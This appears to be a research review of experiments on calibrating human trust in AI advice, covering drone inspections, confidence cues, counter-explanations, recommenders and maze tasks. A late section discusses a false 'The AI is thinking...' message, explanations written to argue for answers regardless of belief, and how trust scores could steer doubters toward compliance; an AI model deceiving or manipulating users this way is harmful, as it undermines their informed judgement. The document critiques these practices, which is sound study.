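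D-prime is useful here because only 10 of the 30 checkpoints had potholes, so someone who always answered "no pothole" would be right about 67% of the time over the whole route. In bad weather, only the text group was more accurate than that. Its d-prime was significantly higher than that of the group without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

The text cue probably helped simply by shifting inspections from the drone to the person, who was more accurate. Manual inspections in bad weather were right 86% of the time. Someone who did 63% of the inspections manually and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time should therefore get about 73% right, close to the text group's 72%.

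### Whether timing or wording made the difference

The results from the group without a cue suggest that a permanent confidence display may not be enough to correct overtrust. These participants could see the drone's reliability and heard the thunder, but carried on as before. Okamura and Yamada suggest that they noticed the indicator without working out what it meant for their choice. A brief message just after a bad choice makes that connection for the user, and trusting users are most likely to need it.

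But the experiment does not show that timing made the difference, because the messages also differed in content. The indicator displayed a reliability level, while the balloon displayed criticism of a choice between two buttons, which is close to telling people to press the other one. Some people may have done so without trusting the drone any less. A fairer test would have shown another group the same balloon at random moments.

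Okamura's later experiments strengthen the evidence that the cue changes behaviour. In one, 70 people had 20 minutes for 24 checkpoints, and all finished, in nine minutes on average. Those who received the text cue chose manual inspection 19% of the time in good weather, 50% in bad weather and 22% when good weather returned. Those without it hardly changed (23%, 28% and 26%). The cue therefore also reduced undertrust, although d-prime in the storm was only slightly higher with it (1.25 against 1.12). In a second version, which began and ended in bad weather, people without cues raised their manual choices from 32% to 63% when the last storm came. They had apparently learned from experience, so a permanent display may be enough if people have time to understand it.

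In the other experiment, 32 people steered a drone along a course and could take over from its autopilot at any time. Those without cues strayed an average of 3.5 metres from the course, compared with 2.4 metres for those with cues, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). People without cues did worse than the autopilot would have done alone (2.7 metres), mainly because they took over too often in good weather while the indicator showed high reliability.

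Warnings triggered by detected overtrust do not always work. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks that compared an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of its own trustworthiness. If trust was too high, it asked the user to verify the output because the system could make mistakes. This warning was given on its own 26 times, and 21 of those times the trust estimate did not change. The study had only 15 participants and did not assign the interventions at random, so it was not a causal test. The warning may have failed because it was generic. It may also have failed because interventions were so frequent. By the designers' thresholds, trust was too high or too low on 103 of 144 steps, and a warning that appears on most steps is little different from one that is always displayed.

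Adjusting for stakes also went wrong. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, which they considered the riskiest, but those tasks triggered the fewest interventions because the gaps between the two estimates happened to be smaller.

### Showing confidence only when it would help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, compared showing an AI's confidence at selected moments with showing it at random ones. Their method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely a person is to give a task to the AI with and without seeing its confidence. It shows the confidence figure when this should bring that likelihood closer to the AI's chance of success. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of reading a distorted word correctly. Pred-RC predicted a 66% chance that the person would rely on the AI if shown the figure and a 35%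 chance if not, so it showed the figure.

The researchers trained the model on 151 people and tested it on 52 others, who each worked through 60 images. When confidence figures appeared at random, people's choices matched the AI's abilities less well as the figures became rarer. With Pred-RC, leaving figures out made little difference. This is better evidence for the effect of timing than the drone experiment, because the content was the same in both conditions. The model could still misjudge people badly. One participant watched the AI fail three times in a row and stopped using it, but the model still predicted about 96% reliance two images later.

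Pred-RC also leaves out the person's skill at the task, which Okamura and Yamada's inequalities include. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 84%, the person should not use the AI at all, but Pred-RC would aim for 70% reliance. *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) uses a similar prediction to choose the explanations most likely to lead the user to the AI's suggestion. This helped when the AI was highly accurate, but would presumably produce overreliance with a poor AI.

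Another option is to compare the user's confidence with the AI's. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) discusses omitting advice, or giving it only on request, when the user is confident. When the AI is more confident, the advice would appear before the user decides. This approach respects the user's autonomy, but users who are confident but wrong would get no help unless they asked.

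In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) estimate how much a piece of information would reduce human error, without using trust or confidence. If people get 30% of similar cases wrong without the information and 22% with it, its value is 8 percentage points. Their program can show information only a limited number of times, so it chooses the cases with the highest positive values. In two user studies, teams did at least as well under this policy as when people decided for themselves when to see the information. However, people may have followed the AI's predictions less when they hadn't asked for them. The estimates are averages over many decision-makers, so a trusting and a distrusting person would see the same information about the same case.

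### Handing the task back

If the software can tell that the human inspects better than it does, it could switch automatic inspection off. Judging by the drone figures, this would have worked better than any warning. Manual inspections in the storm were 86% correct, against 72% for the text group's manual and automatic inspections combined. The 86% may somewhat overstate people's accuracy, since they chose when to inspect manually. But in a preliminary test for Okamura's second experiment, people who had no automatic option still got 79% right in bad weather.

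Okamura's framework leaves the choice with the human, who bears final responsibility for the outcome. A better reason to do so is that estimates of the drone's reliability and the operator's ability may be wrong, since responsibility alone is a weak reason to offer someone an option known to be worse. The experimenters set the drone's reliability themselves and used the average person's ability, but a real system would have to estimate both for the operator at hand. An operator can ignore a mistaken warning more easily than undo a mistaken handover. A person also has to be ready to take over, which is no problem with a photograph of a road but may be one in a moving car.

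Handing tasks back can work when these conditions hold. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI passed some tasks to people. This improved the people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew the AI was passing them tasks.

A system can also ask for help and leave the decision to the person. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested this with image classifiers that were right 80% of the time. Participants saw 50 images with each of two classifiers and had five seconds per image to decide whether to step in. One classifier asked for help based on its ordinary probability score. The other used a separate network trained to recognise its errors.

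In the first round, with eight participants, the better self-assessment halved overreliance, from 4.75 uncorrected errors per session to 2.37. There were about ten wrong labels per session, so the share left uncorrected fell from roughly 48% to 24%. Needless takeovers fell from 9.4 to 4.1, and team accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. A second round with eight more people gave similar results. Both classifiers in that round also used a prediction of participants' trust, so the experiment shows that accurate self-assessment helps, but not whether adapting to trust does. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with experience of AI.

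The adaptation in the first round may even have worked against overtrusting participants. Each time a participant declined a request for help, the system lowered the confidence level at which it would ask again. Participants who ignored requests because they trusted the classifier too much would therefore receive fewer requests.

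## Science questions and diagnoses: reasons for at low trust, reasons against at high trust

The drone in Okamura and Yamada's experiment warned people that their choice might be bad, but gave no reason to doubt a particular inspection. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant whose messages were about the problem itself. People who trusted it little saw reasons why its answer might be right, and people who trusted it a lot saw reasons why it might be wrong.

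### Thirty problems with an imperfect assistant

Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they chose an answer alone, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They immediately learned the correct answer, then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the assistant to help them, based on all the problems so far.

Some participants were laypeople with a university degree, who answered school science questions with two options. The others were doctors, who read the age, sex and symptoms of an invented patient and picked one of four diagnoses. Each version of the experiment had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Laypeople earned a base payment of one dollar and doctors earned two, plus ten cents for every correct final answer in both groups.

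In most of the experiments, the assistant was a simulation that drew a random confidence figure between 50% and 95% for each problem and gave the right answer with that probability. This calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time. Some laypeople had an overconfident assistant instead. When it displayed 80%, for example, its chance of being right averaged 70%. It was right 64% of the time overall. Without help, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

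The simulated assistant's skill never changed, so several mistakes in a row were just bad luck, and a participant whose trust fell to 2 because of them was overreacting. With a real system, the same drop in trust might not be an overreaction.

### How trust predicted the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason counted trust below 5 as low and trust of 9 or 10 as high. When a doctor's first answer differed from the assistant's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses in these cases, compared with 40% otherwise.

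Some of these apparent mistakes were sensible decisions. The doctors were slightly more accurate than the assistant, so they had no general reason to defer to it when they disagreed. A doctor of average skill who had only the confidence figure would do best to switch to the assistant's diagnosis whenever that figure was above 74%. A rough calculation, which treats all cases as equally hard, suggests that this policy would accept 26% of wrong diagnoses and reject 46% of right ones.

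By that standard, the 26% at high trust does not prove carelessness. The 8% looks much better, but it includes the most distrustful doctors, who also rejected a lot of good advice. The 68% at low trust is well above 46% and is harder to excuse. The doctors' figures are therefore clearer evidence of harm from low trust than from high trust.

Asking people to rate their trust probably did not distort their behaviour much. When Srinivasan and Thomason ran the science task without the ratings, people switched to the assistant's answer at almost the same rate (49.9%, compared with 48.6% with the ratings).

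### Reasons for and reasons against

The language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the simulated assistant. One invented patient was a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a hoarse voice, a recent cold and pain around the right tonsil. The assistant correctly diagnosed acute laryngitis. In the supporting explanation, GPT-4o cited the hoarseness and the cold. In the counter-explanation, it repeated that laryngitis was probably right but added that the pain might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

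The table lists what the researchers tried with the simulated assistant.

| What the assistant added | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation, with a compulsory 15-second wait | Trust below 5 | Less underreliance |
| Counter-explanation | Trust above 8 | Overreliance down 10–23%, accuracy up 8–20% |
| Supporting explanations and counter-explanations in the same session | Below 5 and above 8 respectively | Gains at both ends, similar to those from each alone |
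| The message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the answer | Trust below 5 | Little effect |
| A 10-second pause after the answer, with a request to consider it carefully | Trust above 8 | Less overreliance and better accuracy |

Srinivasan and Thomason do not say whether the percentages for counter-explanations are relative or in percentage points. They also do not say which applies to the largest effect in their abstract, a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance. The difference matters because, if overreliance starts at 50%, a 20% cut would leave 40% in relative terms but 30% in points.

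Counter-explanations may have reduced underreliance as well as overreliance. Total inappropriate reliance, which appears to be the sum of the two rates, fell by between 19% and 36%. Since overreliance fell by at most 23%, underreliance must also have fallen in at least one setting. Some people therefore accepted more of the assistant's right answers when they read reasons against its answers.

Reasons against an answer can make a reader surer of it, because there are often only weak objections to a good answer. In one science question about which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts, the right answer was its strong polarity. The best objection GPT-4o could offer was that low pH might help with certain salts. Someone who reads that may well become surer of polarity, an effect that a warning without reasons could not have.

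### The same test with a real language model

The researchers repeated the science task with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and 30 people in each of two groups. The model answered each question ten times. The assistant presented the most common answer and gave its share of the ten runs as the confidence figure. At low trust, people also saw the reasoning from a run that had reached this answer. At high trust, they saw the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if any run had.

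For this version, the levels before and after are available, so the change can be given both ways.

| Measure | No added explanation | Explanation chosen by trust | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreliance, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% | −20.7 | −32% |
| Overreliance, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% | −14.0 | −25% |
| Both rates added together, pooled over low and high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% | −15.3 | −18% |
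| Correct final answers, pooled over low and high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% | +9.4 | +16% |

The last row makes the method look more effective than it is, because the accuracy figures appear to cover only questions where the person and the model first disagreed. If they disagreed as often as laypeople and the calibrated simulated assistant would, those are about 43% of all questions. A gain of 9.4 points on them is then worth about 4 points over all questions answered at low or high trust, and the method changes nothing at middling trust.

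The language-model version has one clear advantage over the simulation. It can show the person a counter-explanation only when the model's ten runs disagree, so the doubts it raises are loosely tied to how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### Doubts instead of silence

Some readers have concluded from Wintersberger and colleagues' driving research that a system should give reasons to people who distrust it and stay silent when trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant also gave reasons for its answer when trust was low, but when trust was high it gave reasons against its answer.

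The experiment tests that difference fairly directly. At high trust, the comparison group saw no added explanation, as the rule prescribes. It did worse than the group that saw counter-explanations in all three settings: laypeople with the calibrated assistant, laypeople with the overconfident one, and doctors. Giving no explanation may still suit a passenger with no controls, but reasons an answer might be wrong can help someone who has to accept or reject it.

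Like the driving rule, the method doesn't account for the assistant's reliability. If the assistant were right 97% of the time, 97 of every 100 counter-explanations would give reasons against a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may matter less when the AI is much more accurate than the person. They suggest comparing trust with the assistant's trustworthiness instead, but did not test this.

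### Why constant explanations did worse

Showing people explanations on every problem, regardless of their trust, helped less than showing explanations selectively. When the assistant was overconfident, highly trusting people who always saw counter-explanations did worse than people who saw none. This is disappointing because people should be most doubtful of an overconfident assistant.

Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations if they see them every time. This is plausible, since someone who has read 20 paragraphs of the form "while I think this is correct, it may not be" will probably skim the next one. Constant explanations also reach people they can only harm, because a supporting explanation may push someone who already trusts the assistant to accept a wrong answer, and a counter-explanation gives someone who distrusts it another excuse to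 reject a right one.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers made the comparison. They assigned people to groups at random but compared only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations could affect who had such moments. A participant who reads a counter-explanation on every problem and still rates the assistant 9 out of 10 is probably unusually trusting, so it is not quite fair to compare that participant with everyone who reached 9 without seeing counter-explanations. The selective groups have the same problem, though less severely, because they saw nothing extra until their trust first crossed a threshold.

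One study that did not adjust explanations to each person's trust got better results when it included reasons to doubt the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves, so they had to judge each answer largely from the material shown with it. There were five groups of 25 people. The table's acceptance rate for wrong answers is calculated from the other published figures.

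| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasons for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |

People who saw only reasons for the answer accepted more answers, both right and wrong. With reasons on both sides, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance of those from 53% to 47% is about six judgements. Overall accuracy was also the same with the full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation. Still, the result counts against concluding that reasons against an answer help only when a system limits how often it gives them. Eight problems may be too few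 for people to tire of such reasons, and a text with both sides may be easier to use than one with only reasons against.

### Small groups, quick feedback and a compulsory wait

Srinivasan and Thomason's percentages are based on few cases. A group of 20 doctors makes 600 decisions, but the assistant would be expected to be right and the doctor's first answer wrong in only about 110 of them, and only some of those would occur when trust was low. They also calculated the rates person by person, leaving out anyone with fewer than three relevant cases. The trends were similar, but this left most groups with fewer than ten people for either error rate at low or high trust. The method may well work for doctors, but these experiments include too few cases to estimate how much it helps.

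Supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, so they may have helped simply by giving people time to reconsider the advice. The "thinking" message also delayed people and had little effect, which is some evidence against this. But that delay came before the answer appeared, when there was nothing to reconsider. A fair test would show distrustful people the answer and make them wait 15 seconds without giving them reasons. At high trust, a pause after the answer helped even without reasons, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may also come from slower reading.

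Participants also learned the correct answer within seconds of every decision. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Without quick feedback, a doctor's trust may depend on their impression of how well the system is doing, which can be wrong. Doctors may also make poor use of the feedback they do get. Physicians, too, "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions", according to the subtitle of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a July 2026 paper by Vinas, Blanco and Matute.

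### Explanations that add weight to a wrong score

Giving reasons to distrustful people is safe only if the reasons do not also persuade them to accept wrong answers. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers even when the explanations contain the evidence of the error.

In one study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. About 40% of them had experience as recruiters. They read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's score. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

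The researchers designed the charts to reveal that the low scores were wrong. For instance, one applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart marked both as negative. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could have seen the problem. Yet people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who saw only the number (p = 0.003). When the scores were accurate, the charts made no detectable difference. People who saw the charts also rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 for people who didn't.

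The comparison of ratings was exploratory. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to make wrong scores more surprising and so easier to spot, but they found no sign of this. They tested only one type of chart and only errors that made applicants look worse. Participants could still partly tell wrong scores from accurate ones, since their ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15.

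The charts changed people's ratings of applicants but had almost no relation to their reported trust. A trust-adaptive system that monitored trust ratings for signs of overreliance would therefore have failed to detect the charts' influence.

The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) offers a likely reason for such results, citing research in which people treated an explanation as a general sign of competence and did not weigh its content. It recommends making users answer a question such as why the advice might be wrong, which is similar to having them write a counter-explanation. The content of an explanation can still matter: *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching by 12%, though it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points.

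### Deciding first, and measuring trust

All of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants had to answer before they saw the advice. Designers often recommend this order to make people think for themselves, but it may change how advice and explanations affect them. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with showing the advice from the start.

The study's 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Half the participants had to give their own answer first, and half of each group saw which three facts about the student best fitted the AI's prediction. Nobody learned the correct answers until the end.

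People who decided before seeing the AI's advice accepted significantly more wrong advice than those who saw it immediately (p = 0.001), with or without explanations. Earlier research had found the opposite. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also describes a study from August 2026 in which people relied more on an AI when they saw its explanation before making their own assessment. No single order of steps seems to protect people on every task, so it would be unsafe to expect the same gains from Srinivasan and Thomason's explanations in a program that shows its advice immediately.

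Explanations affected reported trust differently in the two workflows. Among people who decided before seeing the advice, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among people who saw the advice at once, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. The differences were small, but the interaction between explanations and workflow was significant. The same explanation could therefore move someone towards a trust threshold in one program and away from it in another.

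Spillner and colleagues also found only a weak correlation (0.25) between people's reported trust and how often they agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Srinivasan and Thomason describe a strong correlation. The difference may come from timing, because Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust after every problem and compared the answer with the next decision, whereas Spillner and colleagues used a questionnaire at the end. If so, a trust-adaptive system needs fresh ratings, and a questionnaire that a doctor filled in last month would be of little use.

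### Estimating trust without asking

To do without constant ratings, Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction. One of their formulas raises the estimate after each right answer from the assistant and lowers it after each wrong one, giving more weight to recent answers:

new estimate = r × (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) + (1 − r) × old estimate

The estimate starts at 0, and r sets how quickly it moves. If r is 0.2, two right answers raise it to 0.20 and then 0.36, and a wrong answer brings it down to about 0.09.

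They developed five methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The table gives the correlation between estimated and reported trust, and an F1 score for spotting moments of high or low trust. F1 combines the share of these moments a method finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Correlation | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
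| Assistant's accuracy over the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Assistant's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| The formula above | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same formula, weighted by the assistant's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| A trained model of how trust changes after each problem | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

None of these is accurate enough to run the method. A system with an F1 of 0.5 might give no counter-explanation at half the moments of high trust, and half of those it did give might go to people whose trust was not high. At least the first four methods also require information about whether each answer was right. An assistant in a clinic would not have that information, and if it did, it could correct the answer instead.

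More recent work has not removed the need to ask users how much they trust a system. Ding and colleagues' chatbot logs what the system does, but updates its estimate of trust from the user's own ratings. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) instead has a language model judge from an interaction log how much the user would trust the agent. The user is also simulated, so there is no human trust to check the judgement against. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) asks whether a language model would even reach the same conclusion about a user if given the same text twice.

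Srinivasan and Thomason think a person's expertise, earlier experience with AI and confidence in their own answer may be better clues. Until someone shows that these work, a designer could occasionally ask for a rating or, as the drone program did, look for a pattern of bad choices.

### When adapting becomes manipulation

The message "The AI is thinking..." was false. The researchers had fixed the simulated assistant's answers before the session began, so nothing was happening during the ten seconds. The message was meant to make distrustful people take the answer more seriously by suggesting that effort had gone into it. This is fairly plainly manipulation, because it uses a falsehood to change what people believe about the assistant. It also had little effect, so a designer would gain almost nothing by copying it. The pause at high trust is much easier to defend. The researchers used it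 to ask people to consider the answer carefully, which was an honest request, and it worked better.

Some of the written explanations raise a similar problem. Srinivasan and Thomason told GPT-4o to make a convincing case for whichever answer the simulated assistant had picked, even if GPT-4o did not believe it. The counter-explanations had to say that the answer was probably right, whatever GPT-4o concluded. These instructions are an acceptable compromise in a laboratory simulation, but Srinivasan and Thomason say that they do not condone manipulating users "by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs", and a commercial assistant built in the same way would break that rule. The language-model version comes much closer to following it, because the reasons for and against come from the model's own attempts at the question.

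Even true reasons can mislead when the program shows only one side. A doctor who distrusts the program sees only reasons for a diagnosis, a doctor who trusts it sees only reasons against, and neither knows that their trust score determined which they saw. The defence is that each doctor already leans one way and so gains more from seeing the other side. This holds only if the program judges each doctor's leaning correctly, which the estimation results make doubtful, and if its owner wants accurate decisions. A company that wanted more people to accept its product's advice could use the same trust scores to find doubters and show them reasons to comply, while leaving trusting customers alone.

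Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. A designer could also put the opposing reasons one click away, so that the trust score affects only which reasons appear first. Telling users might weaken the effect, since a doctor who knows that reasons against appear whenever their trust is high may learn to ignore them.

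## Low-stakes recommenders, and experiments that vary the stakes

Srinivasan and Thomason paid the same bonus for a correct diagnosis as for a correct science answer, so their experiments cannot show whether people need more explanation when the stakes are higher. Film, music and shopping recommenders have low stakes, and their explanations usually fit on one line. A streaming service labels a row of films "Because you watched", followed by a title. Amazon tells customers it suggested a product because they bought another.

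Such a line can speed up a choice, since a viewer who hated the named film can skip the whole row. It can also help viewers correct the service's profile of them. A parent who sees a row of suggestions based on a cartoon will realise that the service has mixed up their taste with their child's, and some services let people remove an item from the profile.

The company also wants people to accept the suggestion. "Because you watched" is a supporting explanation, and it may persuade someone to start a film they won't enjoy. A counter-explanation might read "Many people who liked that film gave up on this one after 20 minutes". That would keep some viewers from wasting an evening, but the company has little reason to show it.

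Early research mostly measured whether people accepted recommendations. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl worked with MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding users with similar tastes. They showed 78 users various explanations for a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film after each one. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings did best, and a statement of how often MovieLens had been right in the past also did well. The experiment shows which explanations persuade people to see a film, but it didn't test whether those explanations help people choose films they enjoy.

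Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, found that people who used low-stakes everyday systems usually didn't want explanations. The 21 people they interviewed tended to think that viewing an explanation wasn't worth the effort, and some systems made sense to them without one. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of entries.

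Fourteen people is a small sample, and the diaries would miss cases where someone didn't notice a bad suggestion and so had no reason to want an explanation. Still, 7% is low enough to suggest that an everyday system should show an explanation only when the user clicks for one.

### When reading an explanation pays

The people whom Bunt and colleagues interviewed were weighing a cost against a benefit, and the comparison is easy to write down. Reading an explanation is worth the effort if

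chance that the advice is wrong × loss if it is wrong × chance that the explanation exposes the error > cost of reading

The table shows this calculation for a film and a drug dose. All the numbers are invented, including the values of the viewer's time ($20 an hour) and the doctor's ($180 an hour).

| | Film, one line | Film, a paragraph | Drug dose, a full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the advice is wrong | 30% | 30% | 1% |
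| Loss if it is wrong | $2 | $2 | $20,000 |
| Chance that reading exposes the error | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected saving | 6 cents | 12 cents | $60 |
| Reading time | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Cost of reading | 1 cent | 17 cents | $3 |
| Worth reading? | Yes | No | Yes |

The single line about the film is worth reading because it takes almost no time, but the paragraph is not, even though it is twice as likely to expose a bad suggestion. The dose program is wrong far less often than the film service, yet the benefit of reading its explanation is 20 times the value of the time spent. The loss should include only the harm that remains after any later chance to correct the mistake. It is small for the film partly because the viewer can switch it off, and it would be smaller for the dose if a pharmacist checked every prescription. Doctors are often short of time, which makes a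 minute of their reading time more valuable than an ordinary minute.

Trust affects the calculation because supervisors can act only on their own estimate of the chance of error. Suppose the doctor thinks the program gets one dose in 10,000 wrong, but it actually gets one in 100 wrong. The doctor would estimate that reading the explanation saves 60 cents and costs $3, so skipping it seems sensible, even to a doctor who may care a great deal about the patient. Telling the doctor the program's true error rate would probably do more good than reminding them how dangerous a wrong dose is.

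Because the formula multiplies the chance of error by the loss, a mistake about reliability matters more when the stakes are high. If the viewer misjudges the film service's error rate by one percentage point, they misjudge the value of the line by a fifth of a cent. The same mistake about the dose program shifts the estimated value of its explanation by $60. A film service therefore has little reason to measure its users' trust and adjust its explanations to match, but a hospital might find this worth some effort.

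The formula leaves out the cost of good advice that a supervisor rejects because of an explanation, as might happen with Srinivasan and Thomason's counter-explanations when the assistant is very accurate. Suppose reading the explanation makes the doctor reject 2% of right doses, and each needless rejection costs $500 in delay and extra tests. That adds about $10 to the cost of reading. If the program is wrong once in 100 doses, reading still saves about $47 overall. If it is wrong once in 1,000, reading has an expected saving of only $6 and a total cost of about $13, so the doctor would do better not to read. High stakes are therefore not enough to justify an explanation. It also has to help the supervisor tell right advice from wrong, and the more reliable the program is, the better the explanation has to be at this.

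### Mazes with different rewards

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation. For example, they rarely choose a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI.

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Without an explanation, participants could check its answer only by solving the maze themselves. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward.

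| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drawing the path on a small or medium maze (10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares) | No detectable difference |
| Drawing the path on a large maze (50 × 50 squares) | Lower |
| Listing the path in words ("left, up, right...") instead of drawing it | Higher |
| Drawing the path in blue from the point where it crosses a wall | Fell to 0% |
| Paying 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Lower |

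The explanation made no difference on small mazes because people could solve those almost as quickly as they could follow the path. On large mazes it saved them a lot of work. A list of directions saved them so little work that it did no better than no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why so many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation was a list of the AI's guesses for each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as guessing the total.

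The reward experiment is the closest of these to a test of stakes. Each of its 114 participants solved some large mazes for one cent each and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. But the drawn path, which made the answer easy to check, seems to have had a larger effect than multiplying the reward by 50. The researchers' statistical models gave estimates of 2.47 for the path and 0.93 for the reward, apparently on the same scale. This result is discouraging for designers who hope that people will check carefully simply because a decision is important.

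The researchers also measured how much people would pay for an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits, worth ten cents, for solving a maze without an explanation and earning fewer credits for solving it with one. The lower offer rose or fell after each choice until they had no clear preference. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits, or about two cents, for a drawn path than for a list of directions. They also gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on a medium maze than on a small one.

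Vasconcelos and colleagues call their own task low-stakes. Participants could only miss out on a fifty-cent bonus, whereas a doctor who gives the wrong drug dose harms someone else. People may respond differently when a mistake would harm others, and the researchers decline to guess how far their results extend to such decisions.

The explanations were also unusually good, because a path through a wall is proof anyone can see that the answer is wrong. The blue line reduced overreliance to zero (among only 15 people) because it pointed to that proof. Few real explanations show errors this clearly. The charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study also contained evidence of the errors, but people had to compare each bar with a CV to find it. A patient can have a fever and a shadow on the lung without having pneumonia, so a doctor who checks a program's reasons for that diagnosis may find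 them all true and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

The maze experiment also can't show how trust and stakes interact, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust out of it. They told participants nothing about the AI's accuracy, called its answers "suggestions" and gave no feedback after the practice mazes. It would be useful to know whether a higher reward also makes highly trusting people check the AI's answers, or whether they see no need to. The formula suggests that someone who thought the AI infallible would ignore any reward, because it multiplies the reward by the perceived chance of an error, which for them is zero.

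### Disappointed learners

The calculation counts only two harms from information, the time it takes and the good advice it may lead people to reject. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) found that information can also reduce users' trust in a system, at least among people who have just been disappointed.

The experiment grew out of a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students who had lost marks calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction. They became upset again when the instructor published the original and corrected grades side by side.

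Kizilcec recreated this with 103 people taking an online course. Each wrote an essay, graded it and then received a grade that an algorithm had computed from other learners' marks. One group saw little more than the grade. Another also read that the algorithm had adjusted it for harsh, lenient and inaccurate markers. A third group read this and saw every mark before and after adjustment. The learners then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table gives the average of their answers on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given their own essay.

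| What the learner saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the procedure and all the marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others. This gap disappeared among learners who also read an explanation of the procedure, but returned among those who were shown the full list of marks as well. Kizilcec concludes that a system should tell people how it works, but that too much detail undoes the benefit. The detail may have confused learners, since those who saw all the marks rated their understanding lower than those who read only about the procedure. It may also have drawn their attention back to the bad grade.

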